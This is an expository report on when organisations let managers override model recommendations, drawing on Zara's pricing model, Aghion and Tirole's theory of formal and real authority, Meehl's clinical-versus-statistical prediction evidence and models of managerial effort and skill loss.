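# Following or Overriding AI Recommendations in Organisations, and Who Sets the Objective

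## Who decides when a model advises an organisation

Companies and public bodies use models to recommend actions, such as what to charge for a coat, which loan application to approve or where to send an inspector. A model here is any system that outputs a prediction or a recommended action, from a short scoring formula to a large language model. Someone in the organisation usually keeps the power to accept or reject the recommendation. In this report, "manager" means anyone with that power, including judges, doctors and officials. Managers often keep this power even when the model is right more often than they are, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

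Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, faces a decision of this kind every week of its clearance sales. A sale lasts ten to twelve weeks, and in each country one manager, with a small committee, sets the reduced prices. Managers used to work from a weekly report on stock and sales, and their rule of thumb was to cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale at the current rate of selling. In 2008 Zara adopted a model that forecasts demand and searches for the prices that will bring in the most revenue. A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied what managers did with the model once Zara rolled it out more widely.

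Each week the manager sees a recommended price and a revenue forecast for every price category in a group of products, such as women's outerwear. The manager can confirm the recommended price or enter another one, in which case the model recalculates the forecast. Customers pay the price the manager confirms. A decision to depart from the recommendation is an override, and the freedom to make one is discretion. In the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owns the shops confirmed the recommended price in 61.0% of cases, compared with 46.4% for managers at franchise companies. In a typical override, the manager cut a price that the model had recommended leaving unchanged.

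When a manager confirmed the model's price, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not tell whether the manager had given up a different price on seeing it or already had the same figure in mind. Only the first would be deference, which means adopting the model's recommendation in place of one's own judgement. The manager might also have been rubber-stamping, which means confirming the price without any check that could have led to rejecting it. Rubber-stamping and careful agreement would look the same in Zara's records.

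According to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, a study at a car-parts retailer, most firms let managers override a model's recommendations because managers may have private information, meaning facts about a case that the model lacks. For instance, a country manager might have heard that roadworks are about to close the street outside the largest shop.

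### Four arrangements

At Zara, the model recommends prices, but a manager sets them. This arrangement, in which a person must act before a recommendation takes effect, is called a human in the loop. The law requires it for some decisions.

An organisation can instead let the model's choice stand unless a person changes it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes two versions of a model that allocates work among staff. In one, staff can question its recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any departure. The model is equally accurate in both, but the second version shifts the burden of arguing to the people who disagree with it. The online retailer Zalando also uses a model's prices by default. Managers' overrides made up about 7% of daily prices in the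 period that Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) studied in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*.

Human control shrinks further when a person sees only exceptions. A rule or another model sorts the cases, lets the routine ones through and refers the rest to the person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call this person an approver. Their scale of user roles for AI agents, software that carries out tasks by taking actions in a digital environment, runs from operator, who directs all the work, to observer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), for example, describes an automated check that lets a coding agent's safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer approves each action. The weak point of any such arrangement is the sorting, because a case wrongly classed as routine never reaches a person.

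Finally, an organisation can let the model decide without anyone reviewing individual cases. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) compared this arrangement with the advisory one in an experiment. Participants ran a firm and chose, at the start of each period, whether to use a pricing algorithm. Some could override its price at any time, while for the others the algorithm set every price until the period ended. Even these participants kept some control, because they could judge the algorithm by their profits and decline to use it in the next period.

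Feng and colleagues argue that organisations need not move along this range as models improve, because how far a system acts without its user is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) goes further and objects to the single scale itself. The best-known version, a list of ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control. Shneiderman's counterexample is the surgical robot, which automates a good deal and also gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the four arrangements. They rank only how much of a single case a person must deal with before something happens, and a person who deals with less of each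 case may still have firm control overall.

### Formal and real authority

The formal arrangement also leaves open who controls the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. The paper is about people, but its reasoning also applies to language models, with one change.

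Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one of them would do serious harm. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise that probability by working harder, at a cost. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Before the cost of her own effort, the superior can therefore expect

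E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

The second term covers the cases in which real authority passes to the subordinate. An uninformed superior can refuse his proposal, but her alternatives are to do nothing or to pick blindly and risk the harmful project. Approving is her best option, so she does. If she learns enough to judge for herself in 20% of cases, and the subordinate is informed in 90%, his proposal determines 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all decisions, although she holds formal authority over every one.

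The same reasoning applies when a model takes the subordinate's place, except that a model has no career to advance. Any gap between what it recommends and what the manager would want therefore comes from its errors and from the objective that somebody built into it. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that give the subordinate real authority, and organisations tend to bring in models under these same conditions, when there are many cases and little time.

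Zara's figures only partly support this prediction. For each additional price category in a product group, franchise managers became 1.5 percentage points less likely to override, a weak effect in the predicted direction. Managers of Zara's own shops, however, became 2.6 points more likely to override. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that these managers, who set prices side by side at headquarters, felt they had to prove their worth when their workload grew. A heavy workload can therefore lead managers to return to old habits as well as to follow the model.

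Control can also pass to whoever selects and ranks the options. A recruiter who interviews the top five of 200 applicants still chooses whom to hire, but the ranking has already excluded the other 195, whose applications the recruiter may never have read. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a commercial language model that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. Park also describes "stacked delegation", in which the organisation hands judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The organisation can rewrite its prompts and procedures, but it cannot undo the vendor's training.

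*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing and an executive who approves the result. Each step is competent, but the assumption on which the decision depended may have been lost along the way without anyone intending it. Hill offers a theory and no measurements. He also distinguishes authority, the permission to commit the organisation, from accountability, the duty to explain the decision to people who can question it, and an executive may have both but still have had very little control over the decision.

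### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

A manager with real authority can err by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice. Hill notes that automation researchers call these errors disuse and misuse. Good advice can still turn out badly, so the fair test is whether it was the best choice given what anyone could have known at the time.

Reducing the number of bad recommendations accepted tends to increase the number of good ones overridden, and vice versa, because the manager cannot see directly which recommendations are bad. The manager has only a degree of doubt to go on, and some doubts are mistaken. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. The manager feels some doubt about 60 of the bad ones and 180 of the good ones, and strong doubt about only 20 of the bad ones and 27 of the good ones. Assume, generously, that whenever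 the manager overrides bad advice the replacement is right. The table compares three policies, first counting each error as one unit of loss and then counting each piece of bad advice accepted as ten.

| Policy | Good advice rejected | Bad advice accepted | Total cost, equal errors | Total cost, bad advice ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override on any doubt | 180 | 40 | 220 | 580 |
| Override on strong doubt only | 27 | 80 | 107 | 827 |
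| Never override | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

If following a bad recommendation does as much harm as overriding a good one, the organisation does best to forbid overrides. If a bad recommendation can kill a patient or bankrupt a supplier, the same manager with the same doubts should override freely. The organisation therefore needs to know how much harm each mistake does, as well as how often the model is right. A ban also prevents good overrides along with bad ones, as Huelden and colleagues saw when they blocked managers' price changes at Zalando. To reduce both errors, the organisation needs the manager's doubts to track the model's mistakes more closely, which is why private information matters so much to the argument.

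### The best choice and the aim it serves

All of this assumes that people agree on what makes advice good. The objective is what a decision is meant to achieve, including how to weigh competing aims. A more accurate model helps to identify the choice that best serves a fixed objective. Deciding which objective to serve is a separate question, though people often confuse the two.

Zara's model maximised revenue. The company's managers watched stock, and usually hoped to sell at least 90% of it by the end of the sale. They used stock as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the objective. But the prices that earn the most may leave some stock unsold. A manager who cut a price to clear stock may have misjudged how to earn revenue, or may have thought clearing stock mattered more.

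Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca make a good case that it was a mistake. Zara tied its managers' incentives to the revenue they generated, so they had little personal reason to prefer empty shelves. Adding a measure of revenue to managers' screens had no significant effect, but when Zara put the manager's own figure from the previous year beside it, franchise managers' rate of following the model rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers in Zara's own shops. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Still, it suggests that managers shared the company's aim but had been looking at the wrong number.

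Elsewhere there is no single aim to share. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a discount tool for sales campaigns that handles the two questions in separate parts. One part forecasts sales at each discount. The other picks the discount with the highest value of

long-term profit + w × campaign revenue,

where w is a weight that the company's staff choose. Suppose the forecast is that a 10% discount will bring a long-term profit of 100 and revenue of 200, and that a 30% discount will bring 90 and 230. With w at 0.2 the scores are 140 and 136, and the tool recommends the smaller discount. With w at 0.5 they are 200 and 205, and it recommends the larger one. The forecast has not changed, and no improvement in it could show which weight is right. Pricing managers have to "tell the tool what to do", as Gouttes (2024) puts it in a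 talk on Zalando's pricing.

People who work with AI agents divide the labour in a similar way, though less cleanly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. An automated classifier sorted the decisions, so the percentages are rough. By this estimate, the agent still made nearly a third of the planning decisions, although users could have made them all.

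Views on who should have the last word differ largely in which questions they treat as settled. One view is that an organisation should follow a model that has proved more accurate than its managers, and allow few or no overrides. Another is that managers should have the last word, because they have information about the case that the model lacks and because somebody has to answer for the result. A third is that the objective is itself a political choice, and that taking people out of a decision assumes an agreement about its purpose that may not exist.

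## The case for following the more accurate model

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic case for trusting the model in 1954, in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compares two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula or a table of past results converts the facts into an answer, which is the same whoever applies it. The dispute is only about how to combine the facts, which experts may still have to collect.

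By 1954 researchers had compared experts' predictions with a formula's about 20 times, and the formula did at least as well every time, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 3,000 parolees in Illinois, listed 21 facts about each, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted students' first-year college grades after interviewing them and reading an eight-page form, a personality inventory and several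 test scores. An equation that used only school grades and one aptitude test did about as well for women and better for men.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, across 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. Grove and Meehl report that the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. A clear difference means a gap such as 60% correct against 50%. In most of the studies the experts had information that the formula lacked, which gave them an advantage. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and experience made little difference to the experts' accuracy.

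Formulas have also predicted more accurately than experts in studies of hiring and lending. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples of workers and students. They measured each method by the correlation between its predictions and later results, where 0 means useless predictions and 1 means perfect ones. For job performance, formulas averaged 0.44. Experts averaged 0.28, even though they knew the job and often had more information about the applicant than the formula used. The gap was smaller for promotion, at 0.42 against 0.36, and under the strictest statistical correction it disappeared for two of the five outcomes. In lending, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, cite a study in which loan officers were asked to identify which 30 of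 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and a formula was right 82% of the time.

Dawes (2002) draws the strictest conclusion in *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, arguing that if a well-tested rule predicts better than professionals do, they should use it, "totally absenting themselves from the prediction". In *The ethical implications of Paul Meehl's work*, Dawes (2005) adds that it is unethical for professionals to assume they can do better than the rule just because they feel confident. This applies only to the prediction, so a bank that accepts a formula's estimate of who will default still has to decide how much risk to take.

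### Why simple rules do better

An expert who reads the same file on two different days may judge it differently, perhaps from tiredness or because the last few applicants were unusually strong, whereas a formula gives the same answer each time. To see how much this matters, researchers have built formulas that imitate particular experts, based on how much weight each fact carried in the expert's past judgements. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes a study in which 80 judges at the University of Illinois predicted students' grades. The formula imitating each judge predicted better than the judge did in all 80 cases.

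Dawes at first thought that the imitations kept the expert's knowledge and left out the expert's lapses. Then he had an assistant choose the weights at random but in the right direction, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. The assistant made 10,000 random formulas for each task. The table shows their average correlations with the real outcome in three of the tasks.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Imitations of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes |
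|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades (Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students (Oregon) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights beat the judges in every row. Exact weights matter little in tasks like these, partly because the facts being weighted overlap. Students with high test scores tend to have good grades too, so a formula that gives too much weight to one of the two still ranks students in much the same order. Weights fitted to past outcomes were clearly best for the diagnoses, which covered about 1,200 patients. For the students, equal weights did better than fitted ones, which Dawes attributes to a shortage of cases. An organisation with few records can therefore still use a formula, and *The robust beauty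 of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) recommends equal weights in that case.

The judges did worse than random weights because they changed their weights from one case to the next. For example, a recruiter may count past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for another. Kuncel and colleagues report that earlier research found little or no predictive value in such adjustments, even though they could reflect insight into the individual.

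Experts often notice useful information, but they can combine it badly. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall rating bore almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine ratings predicted survival with modest success.

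Formulas are also easier to correct than human judgement. Dawes and colleagues doubt that many clinical psychologists check years later whether their diagnoses were right, or keep the records they would need to do so. An organisation that records outcomes can refit its formula to them. If a loan officer believes that a founder's character predicts default, the bank can ask officers to rate character, add the rating to the formula and see whether the predictions improve. Defenders of formulas want people to "use their heads to improve their models" in this way.

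Somebody has to do that work, however. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years. Recht also warns that practitioners who defer to software too much lose their expertise. This is a difficulty for defenders of following the model, because they rely on experts to suggest what the formula should include.

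### What a person adds to a model's advice

Dawes and colleagues report that experts who saw a model's answer and could change it did worse than the model alone in the few settings where researchers had tried this. In one experiment, researchers told people about a simple rule that was right 70% of the time, then asked them which baseball players had won an annual award. On average, people did worse than the rule. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who did not, apparently because they used the rule less.

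A formula in Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, shows when to expect this. A person answers a yes-or-no question and then sees the model's answer. If the two agree, the person keeps the answer. If they differ, the person can switch or stand firm. Let pH be the probability that the person's first answer is right and pAI the probability that the model's is. HR, the hit rate, is the share of correct opposing advice that the person accepts. FAR, the false alarm rate, is the share of incorrect opposing advice that the person accepts. If the person's errors are independent of the model's, the final answer is right with probability

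pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI)·(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR.

The first term covers cases in which the person and the model are both right from the start. The second covers cases in which the person rightly keeps their own answer, and the third covers cases in which they rightly switch to the model's.

Suppose a manager is right 70% of the time and the model 85%, and the manager accepts 70% of the correct opposing advice and 30% of the incorrect. The three terms are 0.595, 0.0735 and 0.1785, which add up to 0.847. The advice raises the manager's accuracy well above 70%, but it is still just below the 85% the model would achieve alone.

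With a model that is right 97% of the time, the same manager lowers the score to 0.897. Even a manager who rejected every piece of bad advice would have to accept about 93% of the good advice to match this model. With FAR at zero, the first two terms add up to 0.70, so the third has to add 0.27 out of a possible 0.291. As the model improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the manager to catch, and a disagreement is more likely to mean that the manager is wrong.

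These calculations treat all errors as equally harmful. With the 85% model, the manager's overrides correct an error in 7.35% of all cases and introduce one in 7.65%, so they reduce total harm if accepting bad advice is at least 5% more harmful than rejecting good advice. With the 97% model, they correct an error in 1.47% of cases and introduce one in 8.73%, so accepting bad advice would have to be about six times as harmful as rejecting good advice for the overrides to be worthwhile.

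Real people seem to be less discerning than this manager. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The models were right 77% of the time. When a model disagreed with them, people accepted only 34% of its correct advice, though they rejected 80% of its incorrect advice. In every 100 cases, people and the model disagreed on about 34. Someone who always followed the model would have got 21 of those right, whereas people, at the measured rates, got between 17 and 18 right. People working without advice tended to go wrong on the same cases as the models, but this comparison does not depend on the assumption of independent errors.

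The results behind the average varied widely by task. When judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, people were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and the model 87%. When judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the model 84%, so an organisation that wanted to follow the more accurate judge should have followed the people.

The datasets come from studies published between 2019 and 2024. Many of the participants were members of the public, although the medical data include dermatologists and experienced colonoscopists. The hotel-review model did little more than count words. Today's models are far more capable, so the formula implies that a manager now has to be more discerning to add anything. But an organisation can only estimate pAI from the model's record on decisions like its own. Berger and colleagues would keep people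 involved but have them judge each case without seeing the model's answer.

### The broken leg

People who defend overrides usually point to exceptional cases. Meehl supplied the best-known example himself. A formula puts the chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday at 84%, but a researcher then learns that the professor has broken a leg and is in a hip cast. Meehl agreed that nobody should follow the formula here.

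Grove and Meehl answer that the expert and the formula are right equally often when they agree, so if experts were usually right when they overrode the formula, they would beat it overall. The studies show that they do not, so their overrides tend to be mistakes. A hip cast is also an unusually good reason to override a formula, because anyone can see it and everyone knows what it prevents. A parole board's sense that one prisoner is different from the others is much less reliable and has a much weaker connection with the outcome.

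This is convincing about overrides taken together, but Grove and Meehl admit it does not show that every type of override fails. In many disagreements, the expert has seen nothing exceptional and has only weighed the usual facts inconsistently. A smaller number of overrides could still be well founded, and a ban would prevent those too. They therefore suggest that experts should override only in clear-cut cases, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

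Dawes and colleagues recount that Dawes had tried something similar on the committee that admitted psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. A cut-off based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. The next year Dawes told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly passed on any below it who seemed to have some special strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission, because there was always someone above the cut-off with a similar strength. Dawes's trial could not show whether the rejected applicants would have done well.

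### Where the result applies

Recht accepts the evidence but calls Meehl's comparison "a rigged game". The comparison requires a short list of possible outcomes, such as repayment or default, and machine-readable facts. It also scores each method by its average over many cases. Under that scoring, the best prediction for a case depends only on the scoring rule and on how often each outcome occurs among cases with the same data.

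Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 80 of them will repay. If the score is the share of correct predictions, the best policy is to predict repayment for all of them, which gets 80 right. A loan officer who has seen only the files but feels uneasy about ten applicants might predict that those ten will default. On average, eight of the ten will repay, and the officer will get only 74 predictions right overall. If the scoring rule changes so that missing a default counts five times as much as wrongly predicting one, the best policy is to predict default for all 100. Whoever chooses the metric has therefore already fixed the best action, which Recht calls "metrical determinism".

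The officer can do better than the formula only by knowing something that is not in the files. Meehl's book concludes that "always the actuary will have the final word," and Meehl would test the officer's knowledge too, by counting how often the officer is right when claiming that a case is different. If the officer is still less accurate than the formula, the bank should ignore the claim.

Language models relax the condition about data. In Meehl's time, somebody had to code an interview or a nurse's notes by hand before a formula could use them. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records, and that the range of machine-readable material keeps growing. Grove and Meehl argued that people can code anything they can record in a document, which would mean that language models mainly save labour. Models still can't use facts that nobody has recorded, such as roadworks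 that a country manager has only heard about. The other two conditions have not changed. A plan to reorganise a sales team has no short list of outcomes and often no agreed score, and Meehl thought expert judgement indispensable for open-ended questions.

The old evidence also does not automatically apply to a language model's recommendations. Researchers had checked the winning formulas against real outcomes, and Grove and Meehl warn that an interpretation does not become a statistical prediction just because a computer printed it. A language model may also answer the same case differently if the wording changes, or by chance, which weakens the argument from consistency. By the defenders' standard, a bank should follow a language model on loans only after comparing its lending record with the loan officers'.

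Recht also objects to the averages, because a decision's effect on the person concerned matters more to that person than its average effect. Grove and Meehl had already answered a version of this objection with a thought experiment. A dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette once and offers a choice of two revolvers, one with a single bullet in its six chambers and the other with five. There is no series of games to average over, but any prisoner who wants to live will take the revolver with one bullet. This seems right as an argument about prediction, because frequencies are the best guide even to a single case. But it does not answer Recht's further point that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the score leaves out, because the prisoner has only survival to consider.

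## The case for leaving managers the last word

Someone can accept all of Meehl's evidence and still want managers to have the last word. The evidence concerns average accuracy on familiar kinds of case. A company also has to deal with unrecorded facts and changing markets, and it needs people who can still make these decisions in ten years. Defenders of discretion add that a person must answer for what the company does. These arguments do not depend on any dispute about the objective, so this section assumes for now that everyone wants the same result.

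### Facts the model lacks

Meehl's professor with the broken leg is the clearest case of private information. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) give two workplace examples in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A lorry driver may handle an unusual street layout around a building site better than a self-driving system, and a hiring manager may notice things about an applicant that are not on the CV.

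The standard reply is that people too often see broken legs that aren't there. Suppose 20 professors in 1,000 have a broken leg, and the formula is wrong about all of them but right about 84% of the other 980. A manager who spots 18 of the 20 corrects 18 mistakes. But each false alarm has an 84% chance of replacing a correct prediction with a wrong one, and only a 16% chance of correcting a mistake by luck. The manager therefore makes fewer mistakes than the formula, on average, only with 26 or fewer false alarms among the 980, a rate below 3%.

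Meeting people face to face does not guarantee that kind of judgement. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole decisions in Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, in which interviewers met the prisoners and also had their records. None of the interviewers' ratings correlated above 0.06 with whether the parolee got into trouble over the following year. A formula with three facts about the prisoner's record reached 0.22, which is poor but better. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's account of another study, in which fourteen counsellors interviewed new college students for up to an hour and predicted their grades. Eleven were less accurate than an equation with two variables, and the other three were not significantly better than it.

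Experts have sometimes made better predictions than formulas, but Dawes and colleagues found this only in studies where the expert had more information. When both had the same facts, the formula always did better. In one of the exceptions, an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients made better predictions than a scoring system called APACHE-II, as defenders of private information would expect. A later version, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting who would survive to leave hospital. Once an organisation knows which facts its experts use, it can often record them and improve the formula.

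Adding what managers know to the system's data takes time and works only for facts that come up repeatedly. A hospital can record blood pressure for every patient, but Zara would gain little from a database field for roadworks outside its largest shop, because they may happen once in ten years and affect sales differently each time. The best reason for allowing overrides is that managers know facts like these and the system doesn't.

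Managers' inside information is a weaker reason for letting them adjust everything. Dawes and colleagues cite a study of business forecasts in which Blattberg and Hoch credited the experts with inside information and recommended "50% model and 50% manager". A company can follow that advice by averaging the two forecasts mechanically, so the manager contributes knowledge without having the last word.

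### When conditions change

A model that has learned from past cases can fail when conditions change, and its good record is then misleading. A manager who understands why customers used to buy heavy coats in November may realise that a new competitor or a warm autumn has broken the pattern, well before the change is clear from the sales figures.

The formula from Berger and colleagues shows how much this safeguard could help. When the manager in the earlier example, who is right 70% of the time alone, can override a model that is right 97% of the time, accuracy falls to about 90%. If a change in the market cuts the model's accuracy to 50%, the same manager's overrides raise it to 70%. If all errors are equally serious, the change would have to affect more than a quarter of all cases for a permanent right to override to do more good than harm. This assumes that the manager's own judgement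 stays as accurate after the change, although it too is based on past experience.

An organisation might do better to shift authority as conditions shift. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that it combine the AI's recommendation with one from a separate process that it has already validated:

action taken = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the organisation can change it over time. Suppose the AI recommends ordering 1,000 coats and the reference process recommends 600. With α at 0.8, the company orders 920. If it comes to doubt the AI and lowers α to 0.3, it orders 720.

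This works for quantities but not for yes-or-no decisions such as hiring. It also needs some sign that the AI has become less reliable, and in lending that may not come until borrowers default years later. Managers can be most useful in the meantime. For that they need the power to report a change and suspend the model, which is narrower than a right to reject its advice whenever they choose.

### Effort and initiative

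If the model always prevails, managers have little reason to find out anything for themselves. Aghion and Tirole made a similar argument about human superiors and subordinates. A subordinate benefits from investigating only if it affects the decision, so the more often a well-informed superior steps in, the less the subordinate investigates. Giving the subordinate formal authority encourages initiative, because the superior can no longer overrule a subordinate who has found a good project, but the subordinate may choose a project the superior likes less. Aghion and Tirole also argue that a superior who already knows a subject very well should keep the decision, since the subordinate's initiative then adds little.

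Athey and colleagues adapt this theory to a company with a human manager and an AI. The AI investigates in place of the superior and identifies the company's best project with probability E, at no extra cost. The manager learns what the projects are worth with probability e, which rises with effort that the manager would rather avoid. The company first gives either the manager or the AI final authority. The manager then chooses how hard to work, and whichever party lacks authority reports what it has found.

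When the company and the manager want the same project, the company gets it if either of them finds it, which happens with probability

E + (1 − E)·e.

The manager's effort matters only when the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − E. Let b be the manager's personal benefit from a successful project, and let effort e cost the manager e²/2, a simple case of the paper's cost function. The manager increases effort until the cost of a little more equals its expected benefit, so e = b(1 − E). With b at 0.8, a manager without an AI succeeds 80% of the time. The table shows what happens as the AI improves.

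| AI finds the best project | Manager finds it | At least one finds it | At least one would find it if the manager's effort had not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 48% | 69% | 88% |
| 60% | 32% | 73% | 92% |
| 75% | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 8% | 91% | 98% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An AI that succeeds 60% of the time leaves the company worse off than having no AI, because the manager starts, in the paper's phrase, to "fall asleep at the wheel". The company gains only once the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time, and a perfect AI should make the decision itself. Improving a weak AI can also hurt. Raising its success rate from 20% to 40% lowers the combined success rate of manager and AI from 71% to 69%.

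These figures depend heavily on how well the manager would do without the AI. If the manager alone would succeed only half the time, any AI improves the result under the same calculation. The theory also has the company paying the manager a fixed wage and gaining nothing from the effort saved, whereas a real company could give the manager other work.

In this theory, who has the last word makes no difference when interests coincide completely, which is more awkward for defenders of discretion. Each party would adopt any good project the other found, so the manager works equally hard either way. The result is a warning about introducing a mediocre AI, but it does not support overrides.

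Authority starts to matter when the manager has a personal stake in which project is chosen. Suppose the manager's favourite is worth 90% as much to the company as the company's own favourite, but the manager gets only half as much benefit from the company's favourite as from their own. With an AI that succeeds 60% of the time, the company can expect 77% of the maximum benefit if the manager decides and 72% if the AI does, because a manager with authority works harder. With an AI that succeeds 90% of the time, the company no longer gains from letting the manager decide, since it can expect 90% if the manager decides and 91% if the AI does. People who agree about the objective may also disagree about how to reach it. A manager who is convinced that the model is wrong, but expects its recommendation to be followed anyway, may well stop investigating for the same reason.

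Athey and colleagues reach the odd conclusion that a company that needs human effort may prefer a less reliable AI than it could build. It may even prefer an "antagonistic" one, whose choices the manager dislikes enough to work hard to avoid them. Paying managers for what they find out seems a more sensible first step. Athey told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of the job.

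### Skill and shared knowledge

Lost effort may do more damage over several years than in any single decision. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, which a whole community can share, from knowledge of one's own situation. People often acquire both at once. For instance, a country manager who investigates why coats are not selling in Lisbon may learn something that helps colleagues in Milan.

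When an AI gives good advice about each situation, people have less need to investigate for themselves. Those who investigate less still make better decisions today, but they contribute less to the shared knowledge on which other people and the AI itself depend. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if people reduce their effort sharply enough in response to the AI, and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge can eventually disappear. Welfare may therefore be highest when the AI is less accurate than it could be. They point to a fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as people turned to AI for the same help.

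The theory also contains a remedy, because better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare. The collapse is only partial if AI systems can generate some general knowledge without human effort, so a company has less reason to worry the more its AI can discover on its own.

Individual judgement may decline too. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* summarises a 2026 paper in the *Academy of Management Review* by Lindebaum, Balasubramanian, Ashraf and Haack on the practical wisdom that managers acquire by dealing with real situations and their consequences. They argue that managers under heavy time pressure use generative AI as a shortcut, stop asking questions and seeking other views, and gradually lose the ability to form their own judgement. Managers who know they will have to justify a decision may instead use the tool to test their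 reasoning, and become better at reasoning as a result.

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, notes that the warning in the title is a theory that has not yet been tested. The nearest evidence Nordqvist cites is a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. However, the workers were describing their own behaviour, and the survey could not show which caused which.

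Losing a skill also matters little if nobody will need it again, so the argument is strongest where the organisation still relies on people to handle failures, or to suggest what the model should take into account, as Meehl's followers expect experts to do. Even there, a company could preserve the skill by having managers decide a sample of cases unaided, without giving them the last word on every case.

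### Someone to answer for the decision

According to a popular slogan, "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, credits the line to a 1979 IBM training manual, but its origin is less certain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that the image of the page first appeared online in a tweet in February 2017. The person who posted it said that the page came from internal training in 1979 and that a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched for it several times without success. Branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive, so the page may well be genuine, but it is poor evidence of IBM's policy.

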